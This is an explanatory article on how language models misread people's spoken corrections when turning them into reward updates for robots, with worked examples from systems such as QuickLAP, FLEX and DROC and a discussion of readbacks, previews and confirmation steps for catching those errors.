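# Catching a language model's misreadings of human feedback before a robot learns from them

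## How a language model turns feedback into a robot's training signal, and how the reading goes wrong

People who work beside a robot often want to correct it, and the easiest way is to speak. Robotics researchers now use large language models, the kind of software that runs chatbots, to turn these remarks into training signals. The model converts a remark into a structured output, such as a change to a scoring formula, a rule or a label, and a learning algorithm uses that output to train the robot. The output is the model's *reading* of the feedback. A *misreading* is a reading that differs from what the person meant in a way that would change the robot's behaviour.

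The learning algorithm receives only the language model's reading of the feedback, so a wrong reading changes the robot's behavior as much as a right one. Most correction systems also treat whatever the user says as valid supervision, as *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) observes, though people make mistakes too. Four checks can come before the learning step. The system can show the person its reading and wait for approval, ask a question when a calibrated measure of uncertainty is high, or reword the feedback and see whether the readings agree. People can also review a sample of the readings by hand.

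### Policies, rewards and features

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its actions. It takes in the current state, such as the positions of the arm, the cup and the furniture, and outputs the next movement. Engineers seldom write this rule by hand. Instead, they specify a reward function, which is a formula that scores behaviour, or have the robot learn one. A training or planning algorithm then searches for the behaviour with the highest score.

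The reward usually works on features, which are measurable properties of behaviour such as the distance to a laptop, the tilt of a cup or the length of a path. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

R = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₙΦₙ

Each Φ is the value of one feature over a whole path, and each θ is the weight the robot currently gives that feature. If distance from the laptop has a large weight, paths that stay far from the laptop score well. The robot learns from feedback mostly by changing the θs, and sometimes by changing the list of Φs.

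Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, between an open laptop and the laptop's owner. As the cup passes, she says "Not so close!", meaning close to the laptop. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used a similar scene in their *Masked IRL* experiments, in simulation and with a real arm. The arm delivers a coffee mug in a space that holds a table, a laptop and a person. They point out that if a user says only "Stay away", she could mean any of the three.

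Software transcribes the person's remark and puts it into a prompt with a description of the scene, the list of features and often a record of what she did with her hands. The language model returns its reading, which may be a few numbers, a rule or, in a system called Text2Reward, a complete reward function in code. A learning rule then changes the weights to fit the reading, a planner looks for the best path under the new weights, and the arm moves. A check belongs after the model returns its reading and before the learning rule uses it.

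### What the numbers do

QuickLAP (Quick Language-Action Preference learning; Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes this chain easy to inspect because every quantity in it has a name and a value. It learns from two signals at once: the user makes a physical correction, by pushing the robot or turning the steering wheel of a simulated car, and says something while doing so. The correction is precise but hard to interpret. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also leaves the middle of the lane, and the movement alone does not show which of the two changes the driver wanted, so QuickLAP uses the driver's words to decide.

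For each intervention, the system calls GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, twice. One call returns a mask r, with a 1 for each feature the remark concerns and a 0 for every other. The other returns a shift μ for each feature, which is the amount its weight should change, and a confidence m between 0 and 1. Together these make up the reading. Suppose a driver shouts "Stay away!" while steering around both a cone and a puddle. GPT-4o may then mark both features and return a small shift with moderate confidence. If the driver shouts "Stay away from cones" instead, it should mark only the cone feature and return a large shift with high confidence.

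The update then looks for the weights that best explain the push and the words together. Write δ for the change in one feature's weight, and ΔΦ for the amount by which the user's push raised or lowered that feature. People tend to push a robot toward paths that score better under their true preferences, and this contributes a term δ·ΔΦ. The weight should also stay near its old value unless the mask releases it, which costs Λδ²/2. And δ should lie close to the shift that the language model proposed, which costs (μ − δ)²/2v, where v is a variance that shrinks as the confidence grows. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

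δ = (v·ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ·v + 1)

With the settings that Abi Nader and colleagues list, Λ is about 1 for a feature that the mask switches on and about a million for one that it switches off, so the weight of a switched-off feature hardly moves. Their variance is v = k²(1 − m)² / (m + 0.001)², where k is a constant near 1. When confidence is high, v is close to zero and δ is close to μ, so the shift depends mostly on the words. When confidence is near zero, v is very large and δ is close to ΔΦ for a switched-on feature, so the shift depends mostly on the push. The code also caps each shift at five times the size of ΔΦ, so the words cannot change the weight of a feature that the push left untouched.

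We can apply this rule to the coffee cup with invented numbers. The reward has three features, each between 0 and 1: clearance from the laptop, clearance from the user and directness of the path. All three weights start at 1. The arm can go down the middle or swing over to the user's side or the laptop's side. The middle path scores highest, so the arm takes it. The user says "Not so close!" and lifts the arm a little, which lowers directness by 0.1 and raises both clearances by 0.2. Because both clearances rise by the same amount, her push fits a worry about the laptop and a worry about herself equally well.

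Suppose the model switches on laptop clearance, with a shift of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. With k = 1, the variance is about 0.012, δ is 0.99, and the laptop weight rises to 1.99. If the model instead returns the same shift and confidence for clearance from the user, the user weight rises to 1.99 and the laptop weight does not change.

| Path | Laptop clearance | User clearance | Directness | Score before | Score after correct reading | Score after misreading |
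|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | **2.00** | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| User's side | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.90 | **2.79** | 2.10 |
| Laptop's side | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.90 | 2.10 | **2.79** |

After the misreading, the arm prefers the laptop's side, where the clearance from the laptop is 0.2, down from 0.5 before she spoke. She objected that the cup came too close to her laptop, but the robot has learned to bring it closer. If she had pushed without speaking, both clearance weights would have risen to 1.2 and the arm would have kept to the middle.

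The example also shows why the right time to check is just before the update. At that point the misreading is a short line of output with a 1 on the wrong feature, and anyone who knows what the user meant can see the mistake. Afterwards there is only a weight of 1.99, and nobody can tell from that number whether it came from her words, her push or last week's training.

Delay can also make a misreading harder to correct. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a robot whose instructions a supervising agent can correct while the robot works. When the correction came after three batches of movement commands for the wrong task, the trained policy finished the right task in only 7 percent of episodes. The figure rose to 91 percent when the robot first retraced its movements. Feedback about the motion did little to fix a misunderstood request. On reworded instructions such as "The stove needs to be on now",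 success was 0.57 with motion feedback alone and 0.73 when the agent also rewrote indirect requests as plain commands. These numbers do not transfer directly to reward learning, because that robot was only following instructions. A reward update is in one respect easier to reverse, since the system can restore the old weights once somebody notices the error.

A live correction leaves little time for a check. In a pilot study with a robot arm by Abi Nader and colleagues, capturing the audio took about one second, transcribing it took one to two seconds, and each of the two model calls took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, so roughly three to six seconds passed before any check could begin. A robot arm holding a cup can stop and wait that long, but a car in traffic can't.

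### Kinds of misreading

In the worked case, the language model misread the object, so a shift with the right sign and a sensible size was applied to the wrong feature. The opposite error is to switch off a feature that matters. In Masked IRL, GPT-4o produces a mask that marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to an instruction. If a program then set the irrelevant numbers to zero, one error in the mask could remove the laptop's position from the reward, and no number of demonstrations could restore it. Masked IRL instead penalises the reward for depending on the numbers marked irrelevant but leaves them in place, so the training data can still counteract a bad mask.

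A language model can also identify the right object but get the direction or size of the change wrong. The QuickLAP prompt leaves some room for direction errors because one instruction is to give the magnitude of each change, as a number between 0 and 6, and another is to give a change "with direction". A model that follows the first instruction too literally will drop a minus sign. Direction also depends on the point of view. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, found that people tend to give directions relative to the object at hand, so "move forward a bit", said to a robot opening a drawer, means toward the drawer. Their system, DROC, scales such movements to the size of the object, which is reasonable but still a guess about how far the speaker meant.

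Errors of scope are harder to spot, because the reading looks right in the scene where the person gave the feedback. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop. A robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant something like "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". The laptop rule is too narrow because it lets the robot carry coffee over a phone, and too wide because it makes the robot detour around laptops even when carrying a dry notebook. GIFT uses GPT-4o to infer intent from demonstrations rather than speech, but spoken corrections raise the same difficulty. The broader rule isn't always better, either. A person who puts a paintbrush in a bag may mean "pack art supplies", which would include modelling clay, or "set aside painting supplies", which wouldn't.

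The last kind of misreading occurs when the robot's reward has no feature for what the user cares about. If the coffee robot's reward contains clearance from the user, directness and tilt, but nothing about the laptop, then every possible assignment of masks and shifts is a misreading of "Not so close!" The QuickLAP prompt still requires an answer for every feature. When Abi Nader and colleagues let 15 non-expert participants correct a simulated car, people said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the robot's features directly. Simulated users had never done that, because the researchers had written their sentences with the features in mind. The difference shows up in the results for a version that updated from language alone, which did about as well as the full system in simulation but clearly worse with real people (p = 0.015).

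### Unclear remarks and clear ones

A misreading can come from the wording of the feedback or from the model. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish three terms that robotics papers often use interchangeably. An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct interpretations, and vague when a concept in it has no sharp boundary. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is both, because it doesn't specify which table or how close. Uncertainty, in their usage, is a lack of knowledge, as when the robot cannot see whether a toy car is under the table. Moving the camera may resolve that uncertainty, but it will not reveal which object a user meant by "Not so close!", which is ambiguous about the object and vague about the distance.

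Vague wording measurably increases the error in what the robot learns. In driving simulations, Abi Nader and colleagues tried six phrasings of a request to keep away from a traffic cone and measured the squared error between the learned and true weights after scaling both. The error was 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.277 with "Be careful". Learning from the steering correction alone gave an error of about 0.51, so even a vague remark helped a good deal, at least when GPT-4o could also see how the driver had steered. "Stay away from construction zones" did no better than "Watch out for that thing" (0.209 against 0.206), although a human listener would find it much more informative. The robot's list of features included cones but not construction zones.

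Physical context can help a system interpret a poor utterance. One participant said "coin" for "cone", and since the scene contained a cone and no coin, the system recovered the meaning. Another told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering toward it, and the update that combined speech and steering avoided the shift that the steering alone would have caused. Masked IRL also relies on context. It gives GPT-5 the vague instruction, the user's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks which missing words would explain the difference between the paths. If the demonstration avoids only the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop". If it avoids several objects, GPT-5 returns every version that fits, and the reward model trains on all of them. Hwang and colleagues regard this as extra training data, but some of it may attribute to the user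 a preference she does not hold, and the system never tells her that it found more than one interpretation.

Misreading a clear utterance is a different failure. If the user says "Keep the cup away from my laptop" and the model shifts the weight on clearance from the user, there is no need to ask what she meant, because she named the laptop. Comparing the reading with her sentence would expose the error, but checking the sentence for ambiguity would not.

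How much damage either failure does depends on the confidence attached to it. If the misreading in the table, a shift of 1.0 on the wrong feature, had a confidence of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the variance would rise to about 79, the weight on clearance from the user would rise only to 1.21, and the arm would keep to the middle path. The preferred path changes once that weight passes 1.25, which in this example happens at any confidence above about 0.2. So the formula protects the user from a misreading only when the model reports very low confidence. At a confidence of exactly 1, the variance is zero and the formula applies the whole shift, even to a feature that the mask has switched off.

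All of this relies on a confidence number that GPT-4o is asked to write, with the instruction to "be conservative". The same model that misreads the feedback also rates its confidence in that reading. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that these numbers are reasonably calibrated, meaning they track how often the model is right. They did not test what happens when the numbers are off, and they say that explicit calibration remains an open challenge. Until someone measures calibration for the model and task at hand, a high m is a weak reason to skip a check.

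### One question or several

The wording of the request to the language model matters as much as the wording of the feedback. The best evidence for this comes from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which introduces a system called FLEX. FLEX edits the list of features, while the weights are learned from demonstrations. A feature list can be incomplete, include irrelevant features, or describe the right thing at the wrong level of abstraction, and FLEX has one operation for each fault. ADD prompts the language model to check whether the existing features explain the correction and, if they don't, to propose one new feature and then write the code to compute it. GENERALIZE prompts it for the intent behind the correction and broadens any feature that is too specific for that intent. MASK prompts it separately about whether each feature is still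 relevant. Given the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to electronics, and drop one for an irrelevant bowl.

The researchers compared this with a single request to the same model, GPT-4o, to return the whole updated feature list. They used a nine-by-nine grid world that a robot crosses to reach a goal, with two settings: a kitchen with a hot stove and kettle, and a landscape with lava and a swamp. Each setting also contains a distractor that the user does not care about, a fridge in the kitchen and a meadow in the landscape. In the kitchen, the user's correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove". The seven scenarios differed in the faulty feature list that the robot started from, and therefore in the edits the list needed. The score is a normalised reward averaged over five random layouts, where 1 is the best possible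 path under the user's true preference and 0 is the worst. ALGAE is an earlier method that can only add features.

| Edits the scenario needs | One request | ALGAE | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
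| All three | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

In the add-only row, the robot already represents the goal, the user mentions the stove, and the right response is to add the stove. This is about as easy as a correction gets, but the single request scored 0.64 where FLEX scored 1.00. Yet the single request scored 0.99 when it had to add one feature and remove another, so the difficulty of the correction would not have predicted where GPT-4o failed. The user's sentence was also clear, so these losses come from how the feedback was handled, not from its wording.

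The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work into steps, because FLEX makes more calls to the model than its rival and its prompts contain more guidance, including a warning not to propose a feature merely because an object is present. The score also measures the model's reading of feedback only indirectly, since it depends on a reward that the robot learns from demonstrations after the edit. Every figure in the table comes from GPT-4o, and the newer models that have since overtaken it may need less help. Still, the experiment shows that the same model can read feedback better or worse depending on the procedure used, so an error rate measured with one set of prompts is weak evidence about a system that uses another.

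Dividing the task did not remove misreadings. The FLEX researchers also tested each operation separately on the seven scenarios with 15 further random seeds, for 105 trials per operation, and counted how often the edit differed from the expected one. ADD was wrong in 9 trials (8.6 percent), GENERALIZE in 6 (5.7 percent) and MASK in 4 (3.8 percent). If such errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one wrong edit. This estimate is rough, since a later step in the full system can sometimes undo an earlier error, but the rate is high enough to matter even when the reported scores are near 1.00.

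A robot can behave well for some time even when the language model has misread the feedback. In a scripted sequence of five corrections, an arm carries coffee over a desk and learns to avoid the laptop. At the fourth stage, a phone lies so close to the laptop that any path around one also goes around the other. The user watches the arm, sees nothing wrong and says "Good, don't spill on my laptop", but the robot has no feature for the phone. At the fifth stage, after somebody has taken the laptop away, the arm carries the cup over the phone and the user has to correct it again. A person judging the reading by watching the robot would reasonably have approved it at the fourth stage, from what she could see.

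The same paper reports a study in which 12 people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, typed corrections to a simulated arm. Each participant used FLEX, ALGAE and a method that starts from an exhaustive feature list and only removes items. On seven-point scales, they rated FLEX above ALGAE for understanding their intent (p = 0.006), for task performance (p = 0.035) and for leaving other parts of the task alone (p = 0.047). FLEX's advantage over the removal-only method was significant for understanding intent (p = 0.031) and marginal for leaving other parts of the task alone (p = 0.074). Differences in ease of use were not significant. These results support the claim that people notice when a system can make the edit they are asking for. However, the participants never tried the single request, and the researchers told them what the robot should end up doing, so they weren't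 expressing their own preferences.

FLEX's design limits it in two ways. It treats language as evidence of which features matter, but not of how much they matter, so if the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores the part about distance. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which, as the researchers acknowledge, works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. A user who wants her coffee right next to the laptop, because she drinks it there, may have trouble communicating that preference.

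### Misreadings that come back

The misreadings described so far each spoiled one task, or one sequence of corrections on the same desk. Some systems apply what they learn much more widely. DROC, which Zha and colleagues built on GPT-4, reuses what it learns from corrections so that people don't have to repeat themselves. When a user interrupts, GPT-4 first decides whether the correction concerns the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or the details of a movement ("Move a little bit to the right"). If it concerns a movement, GPT-4 also decides which part of the recent history the words depend on. It can misread the user at either step. In the second, for example, it has to recognize that "Keep going" refers to the last movement, whereas "Now you can continue" refers to what the robot was doing before the interruption.

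At the end of a skill or a plan, GPT-4 extracts what seems reusable from the interaction log, such as that the robot has only one hand, that this user doesn't drink black coffee, or how far to pull a certain drawer. The system saves these notes in a knowledge base under the name of the task. When a new task arrives, GPT-4 selects similar earlier tasks, and the system compares images of the objects involved when the text isn't enough to choose between them. Robot constraints and user preferences can be retrieved for any task.

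This works well when the notes are right. Zha and colleagues corrected the robot on one task, then counted the corrections it needed on a related one. Over three trials per scenario, DROC needed an average of 0.5 corrections for lessons about user preferences, while a version that only retrieved old plans needed 1. For common-sense lessons, DROC needed none on average and the other version needed 1.5.

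Zha and colleagues did not test what happens when a note is wrong, but the system would store and retrieve it in the same way as a correct one. Suppose GPT-4 reads "Not so close!" as a wish about the user's own space and stores "the user wants hot drinks kept away from her". Because the note counts as a preference, the system may retrieve it tomorrow when the arm brings tea and next week when it clears the desk, and each time it will favour the side where the laptop stands. The system does not use the original sentence again, though it might have raised a doubt. Even a correct reading can turn into a wrong note. One lesson in the experiments, "White shelf is full", helped the robot when it next had to put away a DVD, but it stops being true as soon as somebody takes the books out.

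A system with a memory therefore needs two checks, one before a correction changes the robot's current behaviour and another before the summary of that correction is stored. The language model interprets the correction again when it writes the summary, and can get it wrong even if its first interpretation was right. The usual measure of success won't reveal these errors. DROC is designed to reduce the average number of corrections per task, but that number falls whether the robot has understood the user or the user has missed the mistake or given up correcting it.

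## Reading the interpretation back to the user

A readback is a statement or preview of the language model's interpretation, which the user approves or rejects before the robot learns from it. In the coffee scene, the model took "Not so close!" to be about the user instead of her laptop. If the readback is "I'll keep the cup farther from you", she can answer "No, from the laptop" and correct the mistake in a few seconds. If it is "Okay, I won't bring it so close", she'll probably agree, because those are nearly her own words, and the robot will learn from the misreading.

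The designer therefore has to decide what to show the user and what to generate it from. A system could produce "I won't bring it so close" from the user's remark alone, without using the model's interpretation of it, but "farther from you" has to come from the mask that the model returned.

### Forms of readback

Here is how five forms of readback would present the same misreading.

| Form | What the user gets | What it can leave hidden |
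|---|---|---|
| Restated sentence | "I'll keep the cup farther from you." | The size of the change and how widely it applies |
| List of changed settings | Clearance from user: 1.00 to 1.99. Clearance from laptop: 1.00, unchanged. | What the numbers do to the path |
| Explanation of the reward code | "Distance from you now counts about twice as much as distance from the laptop." | A fault in the code that the explanation leaves out |
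| Simulated preview | An animation of the arm carrying the cup along the laptop's side | Whatever this desk layout doesn't bring out |
| Pair of contrasting situations | The arm swings around a person with no laptop nearby, then goes straight past a laptop with nobody nearby | Any difference that this pair doesn't test |

A restated sentence is the easiest to deliver by voice while the user keeps working. A settings list is exact, and a fixed program can print it, but a setting of 1.99 means little to someone who doesn't know that the arm changes sides at 1.25. Lists work better when users recognise the entries. *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023) describes a system that learns tasks in a cooking video game from typed instructions and displays a list of the actions it has learned. More of the study's 12 participants agreed than disagreed that this list was easy to understand, but all 12 had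 a lot of programming experience, which probably helped.

A robot can tell the user the preference behind a decision as well as the decision itself. *A Knowledge Driven Approach to Adaptive Assistance Using Preference Reasoning and Explanation* (Wilson, Gilpin and Rabkina, 2020) sketches a robot that helps a person sort pills. One drug has to be taken before physical activity, and the person has physical therapy at 1 pm on Wednesday. The robot recommends the morning compartment if it has recorded that the person prefers to take the pill hours ahead, and the afternoon compartment if it has recorded that they prefer to take it just before. Because the explanation includes the preference, the person can correct the preference rather than just the placement of one pill. The work is a proof of concept with no language model and no user trial.

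A preview lets the user check a reading without understanding reward weights. The planner computes the path under the proposed weights, and after a misreading, the user might watch a simulated arm carry the cup closer to her laptop than before, which few people would approve. But a preview shows the effect of the whole reward, and the reading is only one part of it. After the correct reading, the arm passes on the user's side and comes closer to her than before, so she may well reject that path too, even though the model understood her correctly. A preview can also fail to reveal a misreading. When the same misreading comes with very low confidence, the animation looks exactly as before, although the weight on the wrong feature still rises a little.

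Animating the arm in two situations can show the user which reading the model made. Suppose a detour adds 0.15 to the clearance from whatever stands near the path and takes 0.2 off directness. The detour is worthwhile only if the weight on that clearance is above 0.2/0.15, or about 1.33. After the misreading, the arm would swing around a person and go straight past a laptop, and after the correct reading it would do the reverse. Pairs can also test scope. In the FLEX sequence, the laptop and the phone were so close together that the arm's path didn't show whether the reading covered the phone. Carrying coffee past a phone on its own would have exposed the gap. Using pairs requires a second animation, and planning under several candidate readings to find scenes where the best paths differ.

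### From the words or from the code

Some systems turn a remark into a reward in two steps, and a readback can come from either step. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between two prompts to GPT-4. The first, the Motion Descriptor, fills in a template in plain English. For a four-legged robot, this gives the torso's height in metres, its tilt in degrees and the compass direction it should face, with optional lines for each foot. The second, the Reward Coder, turns the completed template into function calls that set the reward's targets. The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of penalties, each measuring how far the motion is from one target. A planner then searches in simulation for a motion with a high reward, and the user watches it and types the next instruction.

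Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks on two simulated robots, generating ten rewards for each task and running each reward 50 times. Their system handled 90 percent of the tasks reliably, compared with 50 percent for one that chained ready-made skills. They also removed the Motion Descriptor and had GPT-4 write the reward directly. When asked to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but left out the one for bringing the hand to the handle.

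The description improves the reward, and it would also make a convenient readback because it is short, in ordinary English and already generated. In the published design it goes straight to the Reward Coder, and the user responds only to the motion. She might have caught some errors by reading the description. For the four-legged robot, both prompts tell GPT-4 to use its best judgment when it isn't sure of a value, so some of the numbers are guesses.

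Reading the interpretation back would also show the user when the system cannot represent her request. The template for the robot arm has lines for bringing the hand or an object close to something, for rotating and lifting objects, and for opening or closing a drawer or faucet. It has no line for keeping two things apart. If she said "Not so close!", GPT-4 would have to fill the template with something else, and she would see that her request was missing.

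She could not catch a mistake in the coding step, because the sentence on her screen is taken from the description rather than the code. The description gives angles in degrees, but the code needs radians. If the Reward Coder left out the conversion, a tilt of 30 degrees would become 30 radians, nearly five full turns, and the sentence she saw would still be right. Compass directions are easier to get wrong, because the coding prompt defines east as 0 and west as π and leaves GPT-4 to work out north and south. If GPT-4 swapped them, the robot would head south while the description correctly read "north". Both examples are hypothetical.

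A readback generated from the code lets the user check the coding step, but the system can make mistakes when it translates the code back into words. Even the small pill-sorting example contains such a mistake. The reasoning trace lists the appointment as an activity, while the final explanation lists the user as one. That may be a misprint, but a user who got such an explanation would be checking something other than what the robot had stored.

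A rough calculation shows when the extra translation is worthwhile. Suppose that out of 100 corrections, the model misinterprets 10 and writes the wrong code for another 5 that it interpreted correctly. Assume, generously, that the user notices every readback that doesn't match what she meant. With a readback of the description, she catches the 10 misinterpretations but misses the 5 coding errors. She can catch all 15 with a readback of the code, except for any that the explanation of the code obscures. If it obscures one error in ten, she misses 1.5 on average.

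More generally, let a be the rate of misunderstandings, b the rate of coding errors, and h the share of faulty rewards that the explanation makes look right. The description lets through b, and the code explanation lets through h(a + b). The code is the better source when

h < b / (a + b)

which in this example means less than one third. An explanation can also misdescribe a correct reward, so that the user rejects it for no reason. That wastes her time but doesn't teach the robot anything false.

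Under this condition, the best readback depends on the system. In QuickLAP, fixed arithmetic applies the mask and the shift, so b is close to zero. The best choice there is a sentence that an ordinary program assembles from the returned values, because it needs no second language model. When GPT-4 writes a free-form reward function, b is larger and no fixed sentence pattern can describe the result, so the choice is between a model-written explanation and a preview.

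The designer can also lower h by giving the language model only the code to explain, without the user's remark. A model that sees both may write an explanation that follows the remark rather than the code.

VAL uses GPT to match each step of an instruction to an action the system already has, and GPT sometimes matches badly, for example choosing "move to" for "get an onion". To catch bad matches, a second prompt has GPT turn the chosen action and its objects back into a sentence. This prompt leaves out what the user typed. A third prompt has GPT check whether the new sentence paraphrases the user's. In the study, participants approved or rejected every match by hand, and Lawley and MacLellan calculated that the automatic check would have passed 79 percent of the matches users approved and stopped 99 percent of those they rejected. Seven participants used a version built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and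 five used a version built on GPT-4.

The back-translation hid only about 1 percent of the faults, a very good result. But the game has two built-in actions, and the system learned about ten in all. Describing "get the onion" in a sentence is much easier than accurately describing forty lines of reward code.

### Videos after training

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the user's check comes much later. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 writes a complete reward function in Python, and the system runs the code and sends any error messages back to the model. This cut the error rate from 10 percent to nearly zero, but it only catches code that crashes, so it would miss a reward that runs without errors and keeps the cup away from the wrong thing.

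A learning algorithm then trains a policy on the reward. The user has nothing to judge until this training ends, when she sees videos of the trained robot and a learning curve, but not the code. Her comments go into the next prompt, GPT-4 rewrites the reward, and training starts again.

In one example, the instruction was to make a simulated four-legged robot called Ant lie down. The instruction didn't specify which way up Ant should be, and the trained robot lay the opposite way from what the user wanted. She could correct this with one sentence, but only after a full training run. A readback that named the orientation would have let her catch the problem before training began.

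Videos reveal problems that no earlier readback could. On a task of stacking one cube on another, GPT-4's first rewards failed to train the robot reliably. They described the right goal but were hard to learn from, so a user who read an accurate summary would have approved them. With two rounds of feedback, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100 percent when the prompt had included a worked example from another task, and rose less when it hadn't.

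A viewer who sees a video of the arm dropping the cube can't tell whether the reward specifies the wrong behavior or the training went badly. Xie and colleagues supplied the feedback themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well a user without their background would diagnose such failures.

### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

A robot can also give a readback without words, through the questions it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) studies a robot arm that learns a reward, without a language model, by showing a person two paths and asking which one they prefer. Such robots usually pick the pair whose answer will teach them most, which can mislead the person. A robot that has learned where to stack the dishes, but not how high to carry them, may show one path that stacks them and another that doesn't, because the two differ clearly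 in height. The person concludes that it still hasn't learned about stacking.

Habibian and colleagues had the robot take that inference into account. They summarise what it has learned as z = (μ, σ). For each feature, μ is the average value over the paths the robot might choose given what it has learned so far, and σ is the spread. A stacking distance with mean 0 and spread 0 is settled, while a carrying height with mean 0.5 and spread 0.3 is still open. They assume that a person who sees a question Q expects the two paths in it to reflect z:

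P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and spread of the features in the pair on display. By combining the last few questions, the person arrives at a belief about z. The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

information gained from the answer + λ × the person's belief in the true z

With λ = 0, the robot chooses questions only to improve its own learning. A larger λ favours questions that keep the person informed. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1 and assuming that people remember at least three questions, since in simulation one question was not enough to convey what the robot had learned.

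Purely revealing questions were first tested online, where fifty people watched sets of three questions and correctly judged which of three preferences the robot was unsure about (p < .001). Ten people then taught a real arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task with the combined method and eight with the standard one. They found the combined questions easier, more revealing and better focused (p < .01 for each). The robot's final behaviour matched their preferences about equally well with either method (p = .233).

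A follow-up with ten new participants comes closest to testing a readback. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, however people answered. After twelve combined questions, participants recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup, whereas after twelve standard questions they were unsure about all three. In a dish-stacking task, participants could stop teaching when they thought the robot was ready, which it typically was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six questions with the combined method, but with the standard method they answered all twelve and never felt confident enough to deploy the robot.

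These questions reflect the whole learned reward, so they could expose an error from the words, the push or the update rule. But the robot in the sorting task was uncertain about the cup, and varied it from question to question. A robot that confidently misreads "Not so close!" has settled on the wrong answer, so both paths in its next question may keep well away from the user and pass near the laptop. People would then have to notice what the two paths have in common, which is a different task. The method also takes several questions, and some participants didn't know which part of a pair to attend to.

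### When the user says no

After a rejection, the system should keep the old weights, but it still doesn't know what she meant. In the coffee scene only two features concern closeness, so rejecting one suggests she meant the other. With ten features, nine would remain. As a fallback, QuickLAP could ignore her words and learn from her push alone. The arm would then keep to the middle path, which wouldn't resolve her complaint but would do no new harm.

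If the user explains herself in a new sentence, the language model has to interpret that too, and its new reading needs its own readback. Other forms of input, such as a click, avoid this loop. *Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn spoken requests into plans. Suppose a user says "pack the candy" and the arm reaches for a ball. The model may have planned to pack the ball, or it may have planned correctly while the vision system marked the wrong object. The screen shows the transcribed request, the plan, and the marked object in the camera image, so the user can see which step failed. If the mark is wrong, she clicks on the right object. When the arm has learned a camera movement, the screen shows the intended path and the arm waits for her approval.

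Eight non-experts worked with this system, and it failed 67.1 percent less often than the baselines. The baselines lacked some or all of the system's ability to learn from the user, so that figure doesn't measure the value of the display.

In *ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025), users check the language model's plans before the robot is involved. They describe their goal, such as packing their children's lunches, then type trial requests like "how about packing the hand sanitizer?" and inspect the resulting plans. If a plan is wrong, they define the action themselves by choosing its steps from a drop-down menu, and try again. They can try several phrasings this way without physical risk. The robot study measured how well people and the robot packed lunch bags together, but not how many wrong plans the users caught.

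In VAL, Vocal Sandbox and ProVox, people approve a plan, such as "Pick up the candy, go above the bag, release." The plan lists what the robot will do, so a person can check it in order. A reward, however, affects behaviour only through the planner, and in scenes that nobody has thought of yet. The success of plan readbacks is therefore encouraging for reward readbacks, but it doesn't show how well they would work.

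### Waiting for a yes, or carrying on

With explicit confirmation, the system waits for the user's approval before it learns. In the VAL study, for example, participants had to approve or correct each decision as GPT split an instruction into steps, matched each step to an action, chose the objects involved, and generalised new actions by deciding which parts should vary. They approved 93 percent of the splits, 88 percent of the object choices and 81 percent of the generalisations. They approved 82 percent of the matches with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97 percent with GPT-4.

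With GPT-4, 97 out of 100 questions about matches interrupted the user without changing anything. Many participants complained that the dialogs were tedious, and the system asked again even when they repeated a command such as "press space". But if the errors were independent, about one single-step command in five would go wrong in the splitting, the matching or the choice of objects, even at GPT-4's matching rate.

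With implicit confirmation, the system states its reading and proceeds unless the user stops it. VAL's undo button works similarly. VAL sends each basic action to the game as soon as the user has explained it, because early testers found it confusing to wait for the whole task. The button returns both the game and the learner to the previous prompt. Ten of the 12 participants used it, and the median was six times. Lawley and MacLellan suggest asking for confirmation more strictly early in a dialogue, where a mistake spoils everything after it, and relying on undo later. Outside a game, though, some mistakes can't be undone, such as spilling a cup of coffee.

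Lawley and MacLellan counted approvals and undos but didn't measure time, so the times here for explicit and implicit confirmation are estimates. QuickLAP's delay is three to six seconds. Saying "I'll keep the cup farther from the laptop. Is that right?" takes about four and a half seconds at 150 words a minute. Recording and transcribing the user's "yes" takes another two or three, unless she presses a button instead. An explicitly confirmed correction therefore takes around 9 to 13 seconds from the original remark. The implicit version omits the question and gives her two seconds to object, so it takes around 8 to 11.

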